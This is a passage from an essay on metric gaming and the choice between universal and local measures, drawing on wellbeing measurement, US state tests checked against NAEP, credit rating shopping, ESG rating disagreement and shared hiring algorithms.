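Thoma (2021), in *Weighing the Costs and Benefits of Public Policy*, objects to any single measure, whether it comes from one question or many. Paul Dolan, a happiness researcher, had proposed counting all the effects of a policy in WELLBYs, with extra weight for people who are worse off. Thoma replies that this weighting can make the distribution of WELLBYs fairer but ignores the distribution of everything else, such as opportunities, resources and risks.

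In her example, a government must choose between two policies. One exposes each of ten million people to an extra 0.002 per cent risk of losing 30 WELLBYs. The other exposes a thousand people to an extra 10 per cent risk of the same loss. The first policy will harm about 200 people, for a total loss of 6,000 WELLBYs, while the second will harm about 100, for a total loss of 3,000. Anyone who counts only WELLBYs will choose the second. But many people would think it unfair to put so much risk on so few, and would accept a larger total loss to spread the risk.

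Reasonable people disagree about such questions, and Thoma fears that experts who present a single total will settle them without anyone noticing. She wants governments to see several measures and debate them in public. Her argument would hold even if every score were accurate, but her remedy also affects gaming. Like a dashboard, it makes gaming any one measure less worthwhile but lets a lobbyist pick whichever measure supports his client.

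Mitchell and Alexandrova (2020), in *Well-Being and Pluralism*, describe the many things researchers mean by wellbeing. Some study people's feelings from moment to moment, and others study life satisfaction, flourishing, the satisfaction of preferences, or broader quality of life. Anthropologists often start without a definition, spend time with people, and work out with them what makes a life good in that place. The resulting measure is so local that nobody could use it to rank one village against another.

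Mitchell and Alexandrova think this variety is valuable but fragile. They argue that life satisfaction is gaining ground largely for practical reasons. One question is cheap to add to a large survey, and researchers can compare their results because many surveys already include it. LIBOR spread in a similar way. Their objection is also about fit, but the process they describe is how the stakes attached to a measure become large. Researchers may adopt the life-satisfaction question because it is convenient, without anyone deciding that it is safe enough to determine how governments spend money.

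The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has a related worry, which he calls value capture. A person or community starts with rich values that suit its own circumstances, then encounters a simplified version, usually a number, and begins to pursue that instead. Someone might buy a step counter to get healthier and end up caring about steps even when her knees hurt. A small town that adopts a national wellbeing score might likewise stop asking what its own people need. It might close a choir that matters a great deal to thirty people because the choir barely raises the town's average score.

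Value capture can happen without an attacker, and even when the score is accurate, but it can make gaming harder to notice. A mayor who games a score knows that it no longer measures what the town wanted, and other people in the town may know it too. But nobody will complain if everyone has come to want a higher score for its own sake.

Local measures can therefore be worth having even where nobody would bother to game a universal one. How often they should override a common unit depends partly on how much the options differ in cost per QALY. In the £10 million example, an equal split would be as good as giving everything to A only if the QALY missed at least four-fifths of the good that programme B does. If B cost £12,000 per QALY instead of £50,000, the QALY would have to miss only a sixth. The department would then gain only 83 QALYs by choosing A over an equal split, so it would lose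 little by letting each community decide for itself.

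## State school tests checked against a national test

Each American state chooses its own school tests and pass marks, so the country has about fifty local measures instead of one. Schools and states still raised their scores without a matching rise in learning, although according to the threshold model, having many measures should have protected the tests against gaming. Researchers discovered the mismatch largely by comparing state results with those of a national test that carried no rewards.

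### Fifty tests under one law

The No Child Left Behind Act of 2002 required states to test pupils in reading and mathematics every year from grade 3 to grade 8 and once in high school. All pupils were supposed to be "proficient" by 2014, but each state set its own definition of proficiency. If a school that received federal money for poor pupils missed its targets two years in a row, it had to let pupils transfer to another school. If it kept missing them, it had to offer tutoring, and eventually it could lose its staff or its independence.

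The penalties depended on how many pupils passed, so a state could spare its schools by making the test easier. State officials could also take credit for a high pass rate. They had these reasons to be lenient even without the payments a rating agency might get from its customers.

Some states had attached rewards and penalties to their tests before the Act. In Texas in the 1990s, pupils had to pass the state test to graduate from high school, and districts considered scores when evaluating teachers and principals, and sometimes when setting their pay. Kentucky rewarded or penalised whole schools.

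The national test is the National Assessment of Educational Progress, or NAEP, which the federal government has run since 1969. It tests only a sample of pupils and gives each only some of the questions, so it can cover much more material than an ordinary test. Trained outsiders run the sessions instead of the pupils' own teachers. No pupil or school gets a score, so a school has nothing to gain from doing well.

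### Gains in Texas and Kentucky

*What Do Test Scores in Texas Tell Us?* (Klein, Hamilton and colleagues, 2000) compared gains on the state test with gains on the national test, NAEP, during what admirers called the "Texas miracle". Between 1994 and 1998, white fourth-graders' reading scores rose by 0.31 standard deviations on the state test but by only 0.13 on NAEP. Black and Hispanic pupils together gained 0.15 on NAEP, while one of these groups gained 0.49 on the state test. A gain of 0.15 moves the average pupil to what used to be the 56th percentile, and a gain of 0.49 to the 69th.

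Texas did better in fourth-grade mathematics, where its NAEP gains of 0.25 to 0.43 were well above the national gains, but its gains on the state test were even larger. The two tests also gave different results for the gap between white and black fourth-graders' average reading scores. On NAEP, the gap was a full standard deviation in 1998 and had grown slightly since 1994, while on the state test it was about half as large and shrinking quickly.

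The paper came out two weeks before the 2000 presidential election, in which the governor of Texas was a candidate. Education Next's *RAND versus RAND* notes that the paper seemed to contradict the work of another team at the same research institute, RAND. That team had praised the state's NAEP results that year. The two teams had asked different questions. The other team found that Texas pupils tended to score higher on NAEP than similar pupils elsewhere, which could be true even if the state test greatly exaggerated their improvement.

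In RAND's *The Validity of Gains in Scores on the Kentucky Instructional Results Information* (1998), Daniel Koretz and Sheila Barron investigated how much of the improvement on Kentucky's state test was real. Koretz told Education Week in 2008 that fourth-grade reading scores rose sharply on the state test from 1992 to 1994 but fell slightly on NAEP, the national test. He called the state gains "bogus" because parents care whether their children can read, not how well they do on one particular test.

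### What else could cause the gap

Researchers call it score inflation when test scores rise more than pupils' learning does. A second test with no reward attached can reveal it, because coaching for the first test may help little on the second, while learning to read should help on both.

Suppose that pupils' real improvement adds L to the state score and that inflation adds G. NAEP picks up a share a of the real improvement and a share t of the inflation, where t is transfer. The state score rises by L + G and the NAEP score by aL + tG, so the gap between them is

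(1 − a)L + (1 − t)G.

If NAEP reflects all of the learning and none of the inflation, the gap between the state and NAEP gains equals the inflation. For white fourth-graders in Texas, 0.18 of the 0.31 gain on the state test would then be inflation. If some of the coaching also raised NAEP scores, the gap would understate the inflation.

A gap can also appear without any gaming, because the tests may cover different material. If that explained the Texas reading results, NAEP would have picked up only about 42 per cent of white pupils' real improvement. Klein and his co-authors doubted that reading in Texas could differ so much from reading elsewhere, although they hadn't compared the content of the two tests in detail.

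Pupils may also try less hard on NAEP because it doesn't count. If their effort on it stays the same from year to year, this lowers all the NAEP scores without affecting the gains. But if pupils took the state test more seriously each year, the gap would grow without any extra learning or cheating. I doubt fourth-graders' effort changed enough to explain the whole gap, but it could explain some of it.

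Two other complications make the Texas gap look too small. Some pupils already had nearly perfect scores on the state test, which limited its gains. Texas also left a growing share of disabled pupils out of NAEP while the national share was falling, which probably raised the state's NAEP results.

The same problem led to a long argument in Kentucky, where fourth-grade reading scores on NAEP finally rose in 1998. The Hoover Institution's *Learning from Kentucky's Failed Accountability System* attributes the gain mostly to an increase in the share of pupils excluded from the test, from about 4 to 10 per cent. If the extra 6 per cent would have scored a standard deviation below the rest, excluding them would have raised the average by about 0.06 standard deviations.

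Lauress Wise tried to determine for the federal government whether Kentucky's 1998 gain on NAEP would hold up if the excluded pupils were counted. Nearly all of them had taken the state test, so he used their scores on it to estimate how they would have done on NAEP. This made the state test a check on NAEP, which researchers had earlier used to check the state test. *Ky.'s 1998 NAEP Gains Declared Statistically Significant* (Hoff, 1999) reports that the gain held up, though a critic rejected the method.

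### Coaching and altered answers

Schools can inflate scores without breaking any rules. In Kentucky, teachers credited the early gains much more to test preparation and familiarity with the test than to any improvement in knowledge, according to *Perceived Effects of the Kentucky Instructional Results Information System (KIRIS)* (Koretz, Barron and colleagues, 1996). Texas published its questions after each test and used very similar ones the next year. Some schools there hired outside contractors to help prepare for the test.

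Choosing a test that closely matches the curriculum does little to prevent score inflation. In an exchange published by Education Week (2008), Koretz explains that scores become inflated when teachers neglect material that matters but isn't on the test, even if everything on the test is worth knowing. Kentucky wrote its test to match its standards and still had some of the worst inflation on record. Inflation also depends on teachers being able to predict the questions, which they usually can.

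Texas teachers gave the state test to their own pupils, which made it easier to cheat by helping them or changing their answers. *Two Watches* (reardon, Ho and Min, 2026) cites a 2011 Georgia state investigation of teachers and principals in Atlanta as an example of outright cheating. A comparison with NAEP can't distinguish cheating from coaching, or show which schools are responsible, because NAEP has no results for individual schools.

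In 1997, Klein and his co-authors gave three other tests to about 2,000 fifth-graders in 20 Texas schools a few weeks after the state test. Pupils who did well on the state test also tended to do well on the others. But schools with high average scores on the state test did no better on the others than schools with low ones, and the correlations were mostly close to zero. The same schools tended to do well on all three of the other tests, with correlations of 0.71 to 0.88.

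We would see this pattern if some schools coached or cheated much more than others. Within each school, stronger pupils would still get higher scores, but the school's average would depend largely on how much it had coached or cheated. Schools with many poor pupils did worse on the other tests, as usual, but not consistently worse on the state test. Teachers in low-scoring Texas schools also reported more test preparation. Klein and his colleagues were reluctant to draw conclusions from 20 schools that they hadn't chosen to represent the state.

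Phelps argues in *Source of Lake Wobegon* that lax security causes score inflation and that high stakes don't. The Texas and Kentucky comparisons can't rule this out, because NAEP carried no rewards and was also run by outsiders. But lax security only gives people the opportunity to cheat, and they still need a reason. Lax security also doesn't explain why teachers in Kentucky credited their early gains to test preparation, which is allowed even under the strictest security.

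### Lower pass marks

A state can lower its pass mark so that more pupils pass, even if its schools haven't improved. Federal statisticians compare states' pass marks by placing them on the NAEP scale, which runs from 0 to 500. Yee and Cramer (2026), in *Mapping State Proficiency Standards Onto the NAEP Scales*, explain the method with a state where 70 per cent of pupils pass. If the top 70 per cent of that state's pupils score at least 241 on NAEP, 241 is the equivalent of its pass mark.

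In fourth-grade reading, NAEP's "Basic" level starts at 208 and its "Proficient" level starts at 238. The table covers the 48 states with results in all three years, counting the District of Columbia as a state.

| Year | States with a pass mark below NAEP Basic | States with a pass mark at NAEP Proficient | Points between the highest and lowest pass marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 26 | 2 | 76 |
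| 2019 | 1 | 4 | 38 |
| 2022 | 2 | 6 | 49 |

In 2013 a child rated proficient in one state could fall far short of proficient after moving to another. Most states then adopted new tests, and the lowest pass marks largely disappeared. In 2022 only Iowa and Virginia had pass marks below NAEP Basic.

A low pass mark isn't necessarily gaming. Yee and Cramer stress that states may have good reasons to set a different standard from NAEP's, and a state that openly chooses an easy test isn't deceiving anyone. Lowering the pass mark becomes gaming if the state presents the higher pass rate as progress.

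FutureEd's *The New NAEP Scores Highlight a Standards Gap in Many States* describes how Oklahoma's education department reported in 2024 that the share of fourth-graders proficient in reading had risen by 24 percentage points in two years. The department didn't mention that it had lowered its standards. *State's Academic Progress Stagnant* cites state records, obtained by the news outlet Oklahoma Voice, showing that scores would have been about the same as the year before under the old standards. The change also reversed a 2017 decision to bring the state's standards closer to NAEP's. Oklahoma's NAEP results showed no comparable improvement.

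In the National Center for Education Statistics' *2024 preliminary findings*, the pass marks for fourth-grade reading in Oklahoma, Alaska, Illinois and the District of Columbia have dropped from NAEP Proficient to NAEP Basic. Only Massachusetts and Rhode Island remain at NAEP Proficient. Iowa and Virginia are still below NAEP Basic, as is Maine, which wasn't in the 2022 study. These results come from a quicker method, and in the last round the results for 11 states changed in the official version.

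Even an official drop wouldn't prove that a state had lowered its pass mark, because score inflation has the same effect. Suppose a state's NAEP scores follow a normal distribution with a mean of 220 and a standard deviation of 40, and 60 per cent of its pupils pass the state test. The equivalent pass mark on NAEP is about 210. If coaching raises the pass rate to 70 per cent while NAEP scores stay the same, the equivalent falls to 199, even though the state hasn't changed its test. In Oklahoma, only the state's own records showed that officials were responsible.

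### How much an audit measure can detect

NAEP serves as an audit measure, a check on the state tests that carries no rewards, but it isn't very precise for a single state. It tests about 1,750 pupils in about 100 schools in each state for each grade and subject, so its estimate of a state's improvement over two years is typically off by about 0.045 standard deviations.

Reardon and his co-authors compared 628 pairs of two-year changes in state and NAEP scores between 2009 and 2024, leaving out the pandemic years. On average, state scores improved by about 0.045 standard deviations more than NAEP scores. Earlier studies of other periods had put the difference at about 0.08. The average gap is about as large as NAEP's usual error for one state, so a state that inflates its scores by an average amount could easily go undetected for two years.

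A gap between a state's gains on its own test and its gains on NAEP should get harder to hide over time. If the gap grew by 0.05 every two years, it would reach 0.2 after eight years, while the error in NAEP's estimate of the total change would stay about the same. But many states replace their tests before then, which breaks the comparison. Only about 17 per cent of state results were comparable between 2013 and 2015. Even when a state has good educational reasons for introducing a new test, the change removes the evidence against the old one.

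The gap also varies a lot, and between 2011 and 2013 it averaged zero. Some of the variation may come from real differences in what states teach, or from errors in matching one year's state test to the next.

State tests are useful despite the inflation because they cover nearly every pupil. When Reardon and colleagues combined state results with NAEP's, they could estimate the true change on NAEP with about half the error they got from NAEP alone. Their method gives state gains little weight. By my calculation from their figures, when NAEP results aren't available, an extra 0.1 on a state test adds only about 0.02 to the estimate.

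### Why fifty tests didn't stop the gaming

Dividing the stake among fifty state tests didn't protect the tests, because no school could ever have won the whole stake. The principal of a Texas primary school stood to lose her own reputation and perhaps her job, which would have mattered just as much to her if one test had covered all fifty states. Drilling pupils also requires no large upfront investment that might have deterred a school.

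The stakes attached to each school's score therefore explain much more of the gaming than the number of places that used the test. The evidence isn't perfect, since the average gap stayed about the same after Congress replaced the No Child Left Behind Act in 2015 with a law that left most of the penalties to the states. But many states had recently introduced new tests, and researchers expect scores to inflate fastest in a test's early years, so the new tests may have hidden a drop in gaming.

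A company that coached pupils for the Texas test could sell its materials only in Texas, while a national test with rewards attached to its scores would have given it customers in every state. A national test might therefore have attracted more skilled coaching companies, as the argument against universal measures predicts. It would also have stopped Oklahoma from lowering its own pass mark, but all fifty states would then have had a reason to press the federal government to lower the national one.

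Local tests can sometimes detect score inflation without a universal measure. The three extra tests in the 20 Texas schools did so, and a state could pay for something similar every few years, but its officials might prefer not to know the results. Frey and Gallus hoped that observers would catch a government when one of its indicators diverged from the others, and NAEP provides this kind of check partly because the states don't run it. Comparing pass marks between states does require a measure they all share, because otherwise nobody could tell whether a proficient reader in Iowa would count as proficient in Massachusetts.

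### Rewards on the national test

NAEP results seem more trustworthy than those of the states' own tests, but the changes needed to reward schools for their NAEP scores would remove much of what makes the test hard to game. NAEP would first have to test enough pupils in every school to produce a score for each one. If it then tested every year with similar questions, teachers would learn what to expect and coach for it.

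Congress could instead reward whole states and keep the sample. A single school would then have little reason to coach, because even a sampled school that raised its pupils' scores by half a standard deviation would raise the state average by only 0.005 standard deviations. The state government would have a much stronger reason. It could rewrite the curriculum around NAEP's published framework, or hold weak readers back in grade 3 so that they took the grade 4 test a year later. It could also exclude more pupils from the test, which may have raised Kentucky's results even without a reward. If it found out in advance which schools were in the sample, it would need to coach pupils in only about a hundred schools.

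Even if money depended on its scores, NAEP would probably be harder to game than most state tests. Klein and his co-authors suggest that states use a sample and outside administrators to judge schools, and other tests for decisions about individual pupils. *Alignment, high stakes, and the inflation of test scores* (Koretz, 2005) lists remedies that include less predictable test designs, targets that schools can realistically meet and a larger role for professional judgement. But once money depended on NAEP, gains in its scores would prompt the same doubts as gains on a state test, and researchers would need another test with no rewards attached to check them.

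## Credit ratings and the choice among raters

A company that borrows by selling bonds can often choose which of several agencies will rate them, and it pays the agency it chooses. A school in Massachusetts, by contrast, can't ask for Iowa's lower pass mark. The company's form of metric pluralism encourages measure shopping and can be worse than having only one measure.

### Who pays for a rating

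A credit rating is an agency's opinion of how likely a borrower is to repay. Standard & Poor's (S&P) and Fitch grade bonds from AAA, for an extremely strong borrower, down to D, for one that has defaulted. Bonds rated BBB− or better are investment grade, and investors call the rest junk. Moody's has a similar scale.

Agencies once charged the investors who used their ratings. Becker and Milbourn (2011) explain in *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* that this only worked if customers didn't share what they had bought. Agencies abandoned this model in the early 1970s, as cheap photocopying spread. Since then the issuer (the company or government that sells the bond) has usually paid, and everyone else has read the rating for free. In 2008 S&P charged up to 4.25 basis points for most deals, or $212,500 on a $500 million bond. If a better rating lowered that bond's interest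 rate by a tenth of a percentage point, the issuer would save $500,000 a year and recover the fee in about five months.

Financial rules made a high rating even more valuable. When Becker and Milbourn wrote, American regulators allowed some insurers and savings institutions to hold only investment-grade bonds, and the amount of capital that banks and insurers needed depended on the ratings of their holdings. From 1975 the Securities and Exchange Commission designated the agencies whose ratings counted. An insurer could buy a bond that a designated agency had rated BBB− even if it privately thought the bond deserved BB.

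### The best of several honest ratings

Suppose two agencies estimate a bond's quality and the issuer publishes only the higher estimate. As in the earlier example of measure shopping, the agencies' errors are independent and normally distributed, here with standard deviation σ.

The higher of two numbers equals their average plus half the gap between them. The average of the two estimates is correct in the long run, and the gap between them averages 2σ/√π. The published rating therefore overstates the bond's quality by an average of

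σ/√π ≈ 0.56σ.

The overstatement grows with each agency added, although none of them has to be corrupt, or even careless.

The table applies this to a bond whose true quality is half a standard deviation below the cutoff for investment grade. The last column shows what would happen if investors saw every rating and relied on the average.

| Number of agencies | Average overstatement by the best rating | Chance of investment grade on the best rating | Chance of investment grade on the average rating |
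|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 31% | 31% |
| 2 | 0.56σ | 52% | 24% |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 67% | 19% |
| 5 | 1.16σ | 84% | 13% |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 98% | 6% |

The agencies are equally good in both columns. Adding more agencies helps investors who see all the ratings and harms investors who see only the one the issuer picked.

Issuers had been paying for ratings since the 1970s, so shopping alone doesn't explain why ratings became inflated only in the years before the 2008 financial crisis. In a column on their 2009 research, the economists Skreta and Veldkamp suggest that the growing complexity of the assets triggered the inflation. Agencies nearly agree about a simple bond. If their errors have a standard deviation of a fifth of a rating step, the best of three ratings is on average only 0.17 steps too high, so an issuer gains little by shopping. Agencies disagree much more about a bundle of thousands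 of mortgages. If the standard deviation is two steps, the best of three is on average 1.7 steps too high.

Agencies that rely on the same data and similar models tend to make the same mistakes, so an issuer gains less by shopping for the highest rating. If the correlation between their errors is ρ, the overstatement from shopping is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), so a correlation of 0.75 cuts it in half. But a second opinion then adds little, because its value depends on the same independent errors that issuers exploit by shopping, and all the agencies may be wrong about the same bond.

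### Investors who allow for shopping

An investor who knew that five agencies had looked at a bond could subtract 1.16σ from the published rating. She usually can't know this, because an agency that the issuer turned down publishes nothing. Brian Clarkson, then president of Moody's Investors Service, admitted that "there is a lot of rating shopping that goes on" and said that the market didn't know which agencies had seen a deal without being hired.

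*The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2010) models a market in which some investors understand the rating agencies' incentives and others take ratings at face value. Half of all investments in the model are good. An agency receives an imperfect signal of each investment's quality and proposes a rating. The issuer pays only if it publishes the rating, and no issuer publishes a bad one.

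Suppose each agency's signal is right 80 per cent of the time and the agencies report honestly. With one agency, a bad investment gets a good rating 20 per cent of the time, and with two, it gets at least one 36 per cent of the time. A sophisticated investor who sees a single good rating, and knows that both agencies examined the investment, infers that the other rating was bad. The two ratings cancel out, so she puts the chance that the investment is good at 50 per cent. A trusting investor puts it at 80 per cent and buys too much.

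If both ratings were always public, a second agency could be very useful, because two good ratings would raise the chance to 94 per cent. But Bolton and his co-authors find that, under a wide range of assumptions, the market works better with one agency than with two, because the second gives the issuer another chance to find a flattering rating. Agencies in their model can also lie, and a monopoly has more to gain from lying because a first good rating is worth more to an issuer than a second. But a monopoly probably also has more future business to lose if investors find out.

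A regulator who lets insurers buy any bond with an investment-grade rating relies on ratings as the trusting investor does, but is slower to adjust because rules take longer to change. Chinese banks provide some evidence of this difference. Liu and Wang (2018), in *How Do Regulations Affect Credit Rating?*, counted 180 upgrades of Chinese banks between 2015 and 2017 and only two downgrades, and concluded that the agencies had loosened their standards. Markets reacted worse to upgrades from an agency other than the bank's existing one, where the bank was more likely to have shopped for a rating. Most upgraded banks didn't get cheaper funding. The exceptions were banks that reached AA+ or AAA, which gave them significant advantages under the rules. Investors apparently discounted much of the inflation in ratings, but banks could still gain regulatory advantages from it.

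### What happened when Fitch grew

American policymakers broadly agreed that more competition would improve ratings. Becker and Milbourn tested this using the growth of Fitch, which had long been much smaller than S&P and Moody's. In the median industry, Fitch issued fewer than one in ten corporate bond ratings in 1997 and about a third by 2007.

Fitch's market share grew much faster in some industries than in others. Between the late 1990s and the early 2000s, it rose from 17 to 42 per cent in real estate, but only from 12 to 15 per cent among airlines, shipping and trucking companies. Becker and Milbourn could therefore test whether the two older agencies rated companies differently where Fitch's share had grown more, after allowing for lasting differences between industries and for changes that affected every industry in the same year.

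Ratings were higher where Fitch's share was larger. When its share was 14 percentage points higher, ratings were on average 0.19 steps higher, equivalent to about one company in five moving up a step. When Becker and Milbourn compared each company only with itself and allowed for changes in its finances, the effect fell to about one company in nine and was only marginally significant. For individual bonds, the effect was about one bond in 17. Companies with more debt, which presumably cared more about their ratings, saw larger increases.

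The ratings also became less informative. Companies rated as junk were 7.7 times as likely to default within three years as investment-grade companies where Fitch had a small share, but only 2.2 times as likely where it had a large share. Raising one company in five by a single step could hardly cause such a large drop, so either the agencies became worse at telling safe companies from risky ones or the estimate is imprecise. Imprecision is a real possibility, because only about 190 of more than 18,000 observations were defaults. But evidence from the bond market also suggests that ratings became less informative, since the link between a bond's rating and the interest rate investors demanded was about a third weaker where Fitch's share was large.

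Shopping can't easily explain these results, because S&P and Moody's rated nearly every corporate bond that companies sold to the American public, whether or not the company paid. A company could add a rating from Fitch but couldn't hide the other two. Issuers of mortgage bundles, by contrast, could prevent a rating by withholding the information an agency needed. The corporate bonds that Fitch rated had slightly lower ratings from S&P and Moody's than similar bonds did, which hints that some companies went to Fitch because the older agencies had disappointed them. But this would make ratings look lower where Fitch was active, and they were higher.

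Becker and Milbourn think the most likely explanation is that competition gave the older agencies less reason to protect their reputations. An agency that expects large profits for decades won't risk them for one customer's fee, but it has less to lose if a rival is taking its business. However, Moody's revenue grew nearly fivefold between 1997 and 2007, which should have made its reputation more valuable. Becker and Milbourn answer that the growth came mostly from complex products, which they didn't study, and that a temporary boom can make agencies more tempted to sacrifice their reputations for immediate profit.

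### Studies that disagree

Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) re-examined the same market and found no relation between Fitch's share and the level of ratings after controlling for unobserved differences between industries, which they argue could affect both. Their finding casts doubt on the small rise in ratings, which was the weaker part of Becker and Milbourn's evidence. It doesn't by itself explain why ratings became worse at predicting defaults.

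The effect may also depend on who the new competitor is. *Does competition improve sovereign credit rating quality* examines ratings of governments from 2000 to 2016. S&P and Moody's gave higher ratings after Fitch gained market share but lower ones after a smaller agency, DBRS, did, even though DBRS itself seems to have been relatively lenient.

Competition has sometimes helped. Becker and Milbourn cite Doherty, Kartasheva and Phillips (2008), who found that S&P's entry into the market made ratings of insurance companies more informative. Until then, A.M. Best had been the only rater. They also cite Hong and Kacperczyk (2010), who found that competition had good effects among stock analysts. The institutions that use an analyst's advice pay for it indirectly, and they soon find out whether a forecast was right, whereas a bond may not mature for twenty years. Either difference could explain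 why analysts responded better to competition.

### Who decides which ratings count

The investment bank Lehman Brothers at first used the lower of the S&P and Moody's ratings to classify bonds as investment grade or junk for its index. A company that persuaded one agency to be generous gained nothing unless the other agreed. If the agencies were honest and their errors independent, the bond in the table would have qualified about 10 per cent of the time under this rule, compared with 52 per cent if its issuer had been able to choose the better rating. The rule would also have kept out some good bonds because one agency made a mistake.

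In July 2005 Lehman added Fitch and began to use the middle of the three ratings. This gave a company that could decide whether to get a third rating an extra chance to qualify, without risk. If Fitch's rating was below the other two, the lower of those two became the middle one and the bond kept its old classification. A higher rating from Fitch could improve the classification. If every issuer took the extra chance, the bond in the table would qualify about 23 per cent of the time, still far below the 67 per cent it would get on the best of three ratings. Bongaerts, Cremers and Goetzmann (2010), whom Becker and Milbourn cite, looked for signs that companies shopped for Fitch's rating and found that Fitch didn't tend to give higher ratings at the boundary between junk and investment grade.

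Another approach is to stop issuers from hiding ratings. The three main agencies agreed with Andrew Cuomo, then New York's attorney general, to charge issuers before rating a product, whatever the result. In Bolton and his colleagues' model, this removes the agencies' reason to lie, but issuers can still shop for the best rating, so issuers would also have to publish every rating they asked for. Even then, an issuer could guess which agency will be most generous and ask only that one. An agency paid in advance also has less reason to work carefully, so the three economists want regulators to oversee the agencies' methods too.

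Having many raters protects against gaming if the reader of the score, not its subject, decides which ratings count. An issuer who wins over one lenient agency then gains little, because investors can ignore that agency or average its rating with several others. But the reader must also be the one who loses if the score is wrong. A pension fund manager may be happy with an inflated rating, because it lets him buy a bond that pays more interest, and the pensioners bear most of the loss if it defaults. Investors who already own a bond might not welcome an honest downgrade either.

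Readers who choose the raters may also have to pay for them, and information is hard to sell when customers can pass it on, as became clear with photocopying. A foundation that wanted several independent measures of wellbeing in the places it funds would probably have to pay for them itself, because places that hired their own assessors would have a strong incentive to pick generous ones.

### Ratings of companies' conduct

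Agencies also publish environmental, social and governance (ESG) ratings, which assess how companies treat the environment and their workers and how well they are run. In *Aggregate Confusion*, Berg, Kölbel and Rigobon (2022) studied six prominent agencies and found that they often disagree about the same company. MIT Sloan, where the research took place, reported an average correlation of 0.61 between the ratings of the five agencies covered in an earlier version.

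The agencies disagree because they include different things in their ratings, give them different weights and measure the same things in different ways. Differences in measurement account for 56 per cent of the disagreement. For instance, one agency might judge a company's treatment of its workers by how many leave, and another by how many sue.

This may make it harder for a company to game every rating at once. A company can write an impressive policy on workers' rights in an afternoon, but the policy won't stop staff from leaving or suing. In the terms of the first section, transfer between the ratings is low. But one good rating is enough for a company that only wants something to promote in its annual report.

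If each rating is the company's true quality plus an independent error, a correlation of 0.61 means that 39 per cent of the variation in any one agency's ratings is error. A company of average quality that quotes the best of its five ratings will then look 0.73 standard deviations better than average, ahead of about 77 per cent of companies. The disagreement therefore helps a company that can choose which rating to quote, but an investor who averages all five reduces the share of error to about 11 per cent.

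Some of the disagreement among agencies reflects different priorities rather than error, since people differ about how much carbon emissions matter compared with, say, the independence of a company's board. An investor who chooses the agency that shares her priorities is using the variety sensibly. A fund manager also uses the ratings, but if he chooses whichever agency makes his fund look greenest, he is shopping for a favorable rating, and the savers who buy the fund may never see the other agencies' ratings.

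Berg, Jay and colleagues (2023) oppose imposing a single standard, for nearly the same reason that critics oppose a universal measure. They think a standard would lock in an imperfect measure, that companies would manipulate it, and that researchers would have less reason to look for a better one. They also think the existing ratings, though noisy, contain real information, especially about share returns.

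An investor deciding which agency to trust can check whose past ratings turned out best, but agencies can change those ratings. In slides on the database of Refinitiv, one of the six agencies, Berg shows the same company with three different rating histories, depending on when the researchers downloaded the data. The newer the download, the more closely the old ratings matched share returns. An investor who checked only the latest version might conclude that the ratings had predicted returns better than they had. To check how well the original ratings did, she would need copies saved at the time.

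## Job applicants scored by one algorithm or by many

An investor can average several agencies' ratings of a bond, but an employer that screens job applicants with software may have only one score for each. If many employers buy the same software, that score becomes a universal measure of applicants. Hedden and Raghavan retell the story of Kyle Behm, who learned after a string of rejections that all the firms he had applied to used the same hiring algorithm. It seems to have marked him down for a mental health condition. The objection about gaming concerns the opposite case, in which an applicant works out what the shared algorithm rewards and gets past it at every firm.

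Hedden, a philosopher, and Raghavan, a computer scientist, had often heard versions of this objection in conversation but had not seen it in print. They conclude that it isn't a compelling reason to prefer many algorithms to one.

### Studying or cheating

Their argument draws on a model of how people divide their effort, from Kleinberg and Raghavan's *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2018). A student has a fixed amount of time, and a teacher sees only a test mark and a homework mark. In a simple version, an hour of cheating on the test adds 3 points to the test mark, and an hour of looking up homework answers adds 3 points to the homework mark. An hour of studying adds 2 points to each.

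If the grade depends on the test alone, the student will cheat. If the two marks count equally, an hour of cheating raises the grade by 1.5 points and an hour of studying raises it by 2, so the student will study. Studying is the better choice as long as neither mark makes up more than two-thirds of the grade. Kleinberg and Raghavan give a similar example of a website that ranks restaurants by their reviews and number of visitors. An owner can pay people to write reviews or to visit, but better food will improve both measures.

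Sometimes no choice of weights will work. The student above would have to cheat for 40 minutes on the test and 40 on the homework to get the same marks as from an hour of studying, which takes longer than studying. But if cheating added 5 points an hour, the student would need only 24 minutes on each and could spend the remaining 12 minutes of the hour cheating some more. No grading rule could then make studying worthwhile, provided that a higher mark never lowers the grade.

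Kleinberg and Raghavan prove that this is the only obstacle. If people can't replace the effort the teacher wants with less effort of other kinds, some set of weights will get them to make that effort. A weighted sum is always enough, but the teacher has to know how much each kind of effort adds to each mark.

### Five employers

Hedden and Raghavan apply this reasoning to hiring without giving numbers. Suppose there are five employers and an applicant has a month to prepare. She can spend it learning the quirks of one employer's scoring software, which adds 10 points to her score there and nothing elsewhere, or getting better at the work, which adds 3 points to her score at every employer.

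If all five employers use the same scoring algorithm, the applicant gains 10 points with every employer by gaming it and 3 by improving, so she will game it. Critics of a universal measure worry about this situation.

With five separate scorers, a month of improvement adds 3 points at each employer, or 15 in total, while a month of gaming adds 10 points at just one. Gaming can still be the better choice for the applicant, because she needs only one job. If she is 8 points short at every employer, improvement leaves her 5 points short everywhere, while gaming gets her a job at one of them.

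Hedden and Raghavan suggest that the employers could instead combine their algorithms into one that gives each applicant the average of the five scores. Gaming one scorer then adds 2 points to her average, and improvement adds 3. The table shows which kind of preparation would get her at least one job after a month if every employer requires the same score.

| Points she is short | One shared scorer | Five separate scorers | Average of five scorers |
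|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Either | Either | Either |
| 3 | Either | Either | Improvement only |
| 8 | Gaming only | Gaming only | Neither |

If the employers use the average, an applicant who is 8 points short can't make up the difference in a month. In three months she could add 9 points by improving, but only 6 by gaming three of the scorers. Combining the measures therefore gives her a reason to improve that she wouldn't have if they were kept separate.

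This result depends on the pass mark. *Incentivizing Desirable Effort Profiles in Strategic Classification* (2025) adapts the model to decisions with a pass mark, where people want a reasonably high chance of passing, whereas the student in the original model always wants a higher grade.

Separate measures protect much better when rewards add up than when each employer offers a single job. Suppose five charities each measure a town's wellbeing in their own way and pay £1,000 for every point gained. A town that games one measure by 10 points gets £10,000, and a town that improves by 3 points on all five gets £15,000. A single funder who paid £5,000 for each point gained on the average of the five measures would give the towns the same amounts.

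### Many chances to pass

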